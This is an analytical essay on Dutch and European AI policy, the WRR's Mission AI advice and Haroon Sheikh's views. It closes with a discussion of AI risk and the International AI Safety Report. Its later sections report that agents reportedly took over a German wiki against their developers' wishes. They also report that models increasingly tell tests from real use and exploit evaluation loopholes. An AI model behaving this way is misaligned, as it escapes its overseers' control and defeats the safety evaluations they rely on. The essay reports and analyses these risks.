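Private investors put less money into AI in China than in Europe, yet China has about three times as much computing power as the EU. Public money is part of the explanation. The ministers cite an estimate of $210 billion in Chinese state venture capital for AI between 2013 and 2023. This supports what Sheikh says about strategy and capital.

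The ministers' list of causes also mostly supports him. They mention barriers within the European single market, underdeveloped capital markets, a shortage of start-ups (447 new AI companies in the EU in 2024, against 1,143 in the United States), expensive energy, and talent leaving for America. They add only at the end that the EU concentrated on regulation and paid too little attention to innovation. But barriers in the single market are often differing national rules, and the ministers also mention that companies lack access to good datasets, which privacy law may partly explain. "Perfectly compatible" is therefore too strong. Some rules do get in the way, though there is no evidence in these figures that they are the main reason for such a large gap.

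Sheikh offers little more than encouragement on political disunity. He quotes the poet Hölderlin, who wrote that where there is danger, that which saves also grows. He adds that Europe has never really tried, and that it has achieved greater ideals. The claim that Europe has never really tried has some force, because earlier half-hearted attempts are poor evidence against a serious one, but disunity may be why it never did.

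The EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain, only in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed it. *Middle power AI agency*, from the American think tank Brookings, treats the episode as an example of Europe's fragmentation. But smaller groups of countries can act without waiting for the rest, as the Netherlands, Germany, France and Italy did in autumn 2025 when they founded a consortium to fund open digital infrastructure that public bodies can share.

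### The price of resilience

Sheikh's slides don't estimate what EuroStack would cost. He discusses cost most fully in an interview about *The Netherlands in a Fragmenting World Order*, a 2024 WRR report he co-wrote. The report, which is the council's joint advice, deals with three aims of Dutch policy: resilience, meaning security and protection against shocks; prosperity; and values such as democracy and the rule of law. In *Quality infrastructure in a fragmenting world order*, published by the Dutch accreditation council (RvA), Sheikh explains that these aims reinforced each other for decades after the fall of the Berlin Wall, because growth brought security and helped to spread democracy. He says that they now conflict and that Europe has neglected resilience.

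Sheikh acknowledges that medicines from outside China are more expensive and that doing without American technology requires Europe to invest its own money. He says values sometimes suffer as well, since building strategic infrastructure such as AI data centres soon puts sustainability goals under pressure.

That qualifies his 2023 statement that privacy and innovation can go together, because digital sovereignty and climate policy compete for the same electricity. The two statements are compatible, since in 2023 he was talking about rules for technology rather than building it, but a government that builds its own technology still has to choose between competing goals.

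Sheikh sees a world with five centres of power: the United States, China, the EU, Russia and India. He calls the EU an "unbalanced power", an economic giant that is cautious in geopolitics and often follows rules that others have set. He partly admires China. In 2023 he contrasted its long-term goals with a Dutch government that was mostly "putting out fires", and he objected to the old Western picture of China as a country that only copies. He also regards it as a serious rival, and in the RvA interview he points to its plan to lead the international bodies that set technical standards. A standard for smart cameras, for example, determines which data they store, and companies whose technology becomes the standard gain a lasting advantage.

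He is more hopeful about Europe on standards. It has decades of practice in reconciling national differences, an asset that the 80 per cent figure does not measure and that costs far less than data centres. Europe's influence over standards probably also depends on strong companies, because a country that produces little of a technology will find it hard to set the terms for it.

### Dutch policy since 2025

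The government has moved towards some of these ideas. In December 2025 it responded to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which is separate from the WRR, in the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Kabinetsreactie AIV-advies op AI (kunstmatige intelligentie) in het buitenland beleid* (2025). The ministers endorsed using government purchasing to promote European suppliers and promised to pool the state's buying power. They saw an opening for the Netherlands in AI diplomacy, similar to its earlier role in cybersecurity diplomacy. They wanted to explore joint work on AI capacity with countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Japan, while calling cooperation with the United States "essential".

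In its international AI strategy of 3 July 2026, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, the Dutch cabinet states that complete independence in AI is neither feasible nor desirable. It wants to reduce risky dependencies, spread trade over more partners and invest where the Netherlands is or could become indispensable. EuroStack, by contrast, aims at every layer. The Dutch approach is more affordable for a small country, and ASML gives the Netherlands a real position to defend. But a threat to withhold chip machines would take years to have an effect, so it would be of little use to the tax official on the day an American company suspended the service. The government needs a substitute cloud for that situation, or at least a tested way of falling back on one.

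On 6 November 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, presented the cabinet's general plan for AI. The cabinet writes in the opening of its *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that present choices will determine how much influence the country keeps over the technology. According to IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026), the plan has three pillars: developing and using AI responsibly, having access to advanced technology without depending on a handful of foreign companies, and steering the transition in line with public values. The cabinet chose "open strategic autonomy", which means keeping enough knowledge and capacity to retain access to crucial technology and make its own choices.

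Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, reported that the only sum in the 28-page letter was 120 million euros that the cabinet had already set aside in September for a European AI project. That is less than 1 per cent of what private investors put into European AI in 2024. The cabinet writes that more structural investment is needed but mentions no amounts. Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, called the plan a "toothless tiger". In June 2025, Sheikh had advised the Netherlands that urgency was fine but that the subject also needed attention and money. The plans for computing power and data centres are due in early 2027, so the largest expenses may still be to come.

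### How far this matches the council's advice

The 2026 plan matches Sheikh's views most closely on the choice of domains. The cabinet had declined to choose any in 2022. Sheikh complained about this in 2023 and gave agriculture and health care as examples of what the country could have chosen. The 2026 plan concentrates on five sectors: health care, energy, food production, security and high-tech industry.

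This is a choice, and it includes both of Sheikh's examples, but it is a broad one. The cabinet had already said in 2022 that three of the five sectors would "in any case" benefit. The government also changed the list within months, giving priority in its July strategy to logistics and life sciences, which includes health care, but not to energy. Without a budget for each sector, it is hard to tell whether the practical work of fitting AI into them will follow.

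The government follows much of the council's advice on alliances, which the council called AI diplomacy. It works mainly through the EU, and its November plan lists Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as "middle powers" with which it wants to cooperate. In his talk, Sheikh also named Canada, Japan and South Korea among the countries that were building new partnerships. The emphasis differs, however, because the council wanted less talk of a race between nations, while ministers now introduce AI as part of a struggle for power between states. The government has also joined Pax Silica, so it is building closer ties with Washington while it looks for other partners. This is understandable, given how much of the world's computing power is American.

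None of this proves that the government was following the WRR. The council's vocabulary has evidently lasted, since the first sentence of the July strategy calls AI a "system technology" and a 2025 paper to the Tweede Kamer still lists the government's reply to *Mission AI* among the documents that describe its policy. There is no similar evidence that the council influenced the choice of sectors. The December 2025 letter mentions Sheikh, but only for his part in the international panel on AI safety. The November plan calls ASML a unique asset in the global "AI stack", but that expression is common in the industry and may not come from his book. Sheikh himself told the RvA that governments adopt some of the council's recommendations and not others, and that ideas sometimes gain support only when circumstances change. That could have happened here, though the change in circumstances might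 have produced the same policy without the council.

The AI-Deltaplan, a 2025 strategy from the AI Plan initiative, has a better-documented influence. The Rathenau Instituut writes that the 2026 coalition agreement followed it and another report in making AI and digitalisation one of four priorities of industrial policy. On the day of the November plan, the cabinet also sent parliament its *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), a reply to the AI-Deltaplan and to *Europe2031*, a scenario of what could happen if Europe's AI strategy is too timid. The cabinet agreed with the central message of both publications that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their future.

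### Citizens and the coalition's criticism

The ZZD-coalitie ("careful and caring digital") objects to this influence. In 2025 it and more than 700 citizens and academics asked for transparency, public AI infrastructure and councils in which citizens could take part. It argues that the cabinet listened to a small group of entrepreneurs and lobbyists behind the AI-Deltaplan and *Europe2031* and left out the wider public. It cites, as one example, a Microsoft data centre in Sloterdijk, Amsterdam, which it says went ahead without democratic deliberation. It also accuses the cabinet of something like "sovereignty washing", using European independence to justify projects that concentrate power and profit in a few companies.

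The last charge identifies a gap in the argument for sovereignty. If the tax authority moved from Microsoft to a large European cloud company, the American government would lose its power over the service, but taxpayers would have no more say in it than before. Sheikh's concept of digital sovereignty is about states and the EU, and a state can have it while its citizens have very little influence. The coalition is less convincing when it dismisses *Europe2031* for assuming that advanced AI will keep improving as developers scale it up, since the models have continued to improve quickly.

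The government is not known to have replied to the coalition. The plan does provide for public dialogues in 2027 and 2028, in which people can discuss the opportunities and limits of AI through a government website. By then the cabinet will have chosen its sectors and, if it keeps to its timetable, published its plans for computing power and data centres. The WRR's recommendation to strengthen civil-society groups went further than this. The dialogues could still give citizens some influence if the cabinet were prepared to change its plans in response, and it would help to discuss data centres before their sites are fixed.

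## AI risk and the International AI Safety Report

The WRR's public message about extreme AI risk was brief. In its animation for *Mission AI*, it explained demystification as "puncturing unrealistic doomsday scenarios" and overly high expectations. The University of Twente similarly advertised a lecture by Sheikh in October 2023, promising that he would debunk "hypes and sci-fi scenarios". It mentioned speculation about "self-aware" AI and a call by Elon Musk and others for a six-month pause, and asked how useful a pause would be. These are the organiser's words and don't show what Sheikh told the audience.

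The book is more careful than the animation. It treats two fears as myths: that AI will soon equal human intelligence, and that malign AI could turn against people. The WRR wrote that human-level AI was far beyond current methods, but that the goal deserved to be taken "very seriously" because companies were investing heavily in it. The council used an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who finds it odd that people building a train bound for a cliff should tell everybody not to worry because the fuel will run out first.

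The council responded to the second fear by arguing that stories about artificial creatures that punish their makers, from Prometheus to *Frankenstein*, are much older than computers. It saw little reason to expect a machine to develop a lust for power or a fear of death. It quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks people who expect this confuse intelligence with motivation. Malign AI would also require human-level AI, which the council considered very distant.

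The council took another danger more seriously, that a system might pursue a badly chosen goal very efficiently. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine designed to make as many paper clips as possible first wipes out humanity so that nobody can interfere. In Russell's more everyday example, a social media algorithm has to maximise clicks on advertisements. People with extreme views are easier to predict, so the algorithm nudges users towards extreme content, although nobody programmed it to do so.

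So the council rejected a story about evil motives but accepted that software can do great harm without them. The paper-clip machine also doesn't need to fear death to resist people, because it resists them only to protect its goal. Anyone who knew only the animation would miss this distinction between evil motives and harmful goals.

### The distraction argument

The council's main practical objection to the malign-AI story was that it distracts people from more serious threats. Its examples in that passage are missiles and badly chosen goals. Surveillance, the imbalance between public and private parties, and the concentration of power come up only much later in the book, in the advice on legislation. Put together, these passages give the following argument:

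1. Stories about machines that turn on people are vivid and attract a lot of attention.
2. Attention is limited, so other dangers get less of it.
3. Surveillance, the gap between public and private power, and the concentration of power are already happening.
4. The vivid stories are unrealistic.
5. Therefore government should puncture the stories and deal with the other three.

The third premise is well supported. The council pointed to companies that make money by tracking people and to the very few providers that dominated some essential services in Dutch higher education. It also worried that private parties with cameras, drones and sensors might come to know more about public space than the authorities do.

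The first premise is truer of films than of public opinion. In a 2018 survey that the council cites, less educated Dutch people worried about losing jobs and the "human factor", while highly educated people worried particularly about privacy and a lack of control over AI systems. Privacy is close to the council's own concern about surveillance, so at least some of the public was already worrying about the right things.

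The council supports the second premise with an example from the debate on self-driving cars. People argue about whom a car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, although simpler driver-assistance systems have already been involved in deaths and injuries. That complaint is fair, but a philosophical puzzle about a crash is not a doomsday scenario. Dutch policy also shows little sign of being distracted by such scenarios. The cabinet left most of the action on surveillance to the EU because it thought European rules would work better.

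The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is also its weakest point, because a vivid fear can also be well founded. The council describes how Thomas Edison tried to frighten people away from his rival's alternating current. He used it in experiments on a dog to show that it could kill, and campaigned for its use in the electric chair. Edison had a commercial motive and exaggerated the contrast with his own system, but alternating current does kill people, which is one reason houses have fuses and insulated wires. Similarly, the long history of *Frankenstein* stories may explain why people fear AI, but it cannot show whether that fear is justified.

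The evidence has also changed since the council finished its text in 2021. The council did not update the text for the 2023 edition. To illustrate how little common sense AI had, it mentioned that programs struggled to say whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Chatbots now answer such questions easily.

AI agents have also reportedly acted against their developers' wishes outside the laboratory. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits it needs new rules for rogue AI incidents* (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki months before a much bigger breach, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, became public. OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. The wiki takeover was far from a catastrophe, but it makes "unrealistic" a poor description of agents getting out of control.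 It can also be explained without malice, so it fits the danger that the council did take seriously.

The case also shows that paying attention to extreme risk does not have to mean neglecting corporate power. OpenAI was deciding for itself which incidents to disclose. A government needs access to information that companies hold whether it worries about losing control of AI or about the power of those companies.

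### How the international report works

Sheikh has had an advisory role in the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI risk that governments set up. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, thirty countries agreed to develop a shared scientific account of the most advanced AI. The UK, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the work. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. That edition summarises evidence and recommends no policies, according to its official web page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026.

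The Expert Advisory Panel consists of people nominated by the participating countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The UK government took its guiding principles partly from similar bodies, such as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists first commented on early drafts. The panel then reviewed a combined draft, as did senior scientists and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate. They had full discretion over the text, and Bengio had final responsibility.

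Experts on AI risk disagree a great deal. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice about the panel's working methods, the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and it can record dissenting views if attempts at consensus fail.

Sheikh is the Dutch nominee on the UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, dated 4 July 2025, between the two editions. He joined in 2024, so he was presumably already a member when the first edition appeared. He was probably still a member for the second, since the Dutch government mentioned his part in the panel in December 2025. This is unconfirmed because the 2026 edition lists only the nominating countries and organisations, including the Netherlands, and refers readers to a website for the names.

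The July 2025 list of panel members includes Canada's chief science adviser, Sony's chief technology officer for Japan, and civil servants from several other countries. Members advise Bengio and are also expected to promote the findings at home. This gives Sheikh a reason to talk about the report in the Netherlands, but its findings are not necessarily his views. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy, and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser or the chair.

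### The findings of the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues define "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A hijacked wiki falls well short of that, assuming somebody could still switch the agents off. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Agents can now complete much longer tasks.

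The International AI Safety Report raises a more specific concern about safety tests. It has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might therefore do well in a test and behave differently afterwards, and developers could miss a dangerous capability. This also weakens the reassuring half of the finding, because evaluators rely on such tests to establish what a model cannot do.

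The other main findings concern deliberate misuse and wider effects on society:

| Risk | Evidence up to December 2025 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images | Many documented cases | How common and how serious they are |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human text | How far real-world use, not yet widespread, will grow |
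| Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition; criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices | How much practical obstacles still hold people back |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment, but signs of lower demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing | Whether new jobs will make up for lost ones |
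| Human autonomy | Signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking; a small share of users of "AI companions" show more loneliness | How far these early results hold |

The evidence is strongest for harms that have already happened. For risks from future systems, Bengio and colleagues rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI starts to speed up AI research. This leaves governments with what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave society unprotected. It closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma, on which the WRR based its own case for early preparation.

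The findings on safeguards complicate the case for digital sovereignty. An open model protects a public body against a cut-off because nobody can take the model back, but Bengio and colleagues list this as a safety problem because the developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards more easily. A government that uses open models for independence takes on part of this problem, though the risk is probably small for a modest model that summarises letters.

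### Conflict with demystification

The international report arguably undermines the council's aims. The council wanted less talk of doomsday, but this official report, which has advisers from more than thirty countries and organisations, devotes a section to loss of control. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Its chapter on risks has no separate section on surveillance or the market power of technology companies. It therefore gives ministers little information about the problems that the council most wanted the state to tackle.

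Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's scope partly to complement a United Nations scientific panel that looks at broader effects. This division of labour is sensible if governments give the panel's work as much attention.

The report can be seen as an example of demystification, since the council's aim was to replace myths with understanding. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control without reference to evil machines, distinguish documented harm from theory, and state that the systems they assessed could not yet cause such a loss of control. They also involved people with different views on whether to expect disaster. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal" technology, was a senior adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group. Russell, whose warnings the council had used, was also an adviser.

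The second case is stronger, because demystification is a method with no fixed result. If the evidence for a frightening scenario improves, a government that wants the public to understand AI has to tell people so. The council's 2021 estimate that human-level AI was very distant has aged badly, and so has its animation, which told viewers to expect the doomsday scenarios to prove unfounded.

### Sheikh's own statements

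In the May 2023 interview with de Jong, Sheikh said that ChatGPT had suddenly made many of the council's questions about "control and coordination" very relevant and that AI's disruptive impact was clearer than ever. He was talking about how the Dutch government should prepare, so "control" probably means public steering of the technology rather than preventing AI systems from escaping human control.

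He described demystification as making the population more "AI-literate", so that people can tell what is real and are not easily fooled. This helps against fraud and fake images, but it would do little about a model that behaves differently when tested, which is a problem for developers and supervisors to address.

A limited search of Sheikh's columns and interviews found no statement in his own name on loss of control, human-level AI or a pause in development, though he may well have discussed these subjects in his newspaper column. His seat on the panel does not establish his views on them, since a member can comment on a draft and still disagree with the published text.
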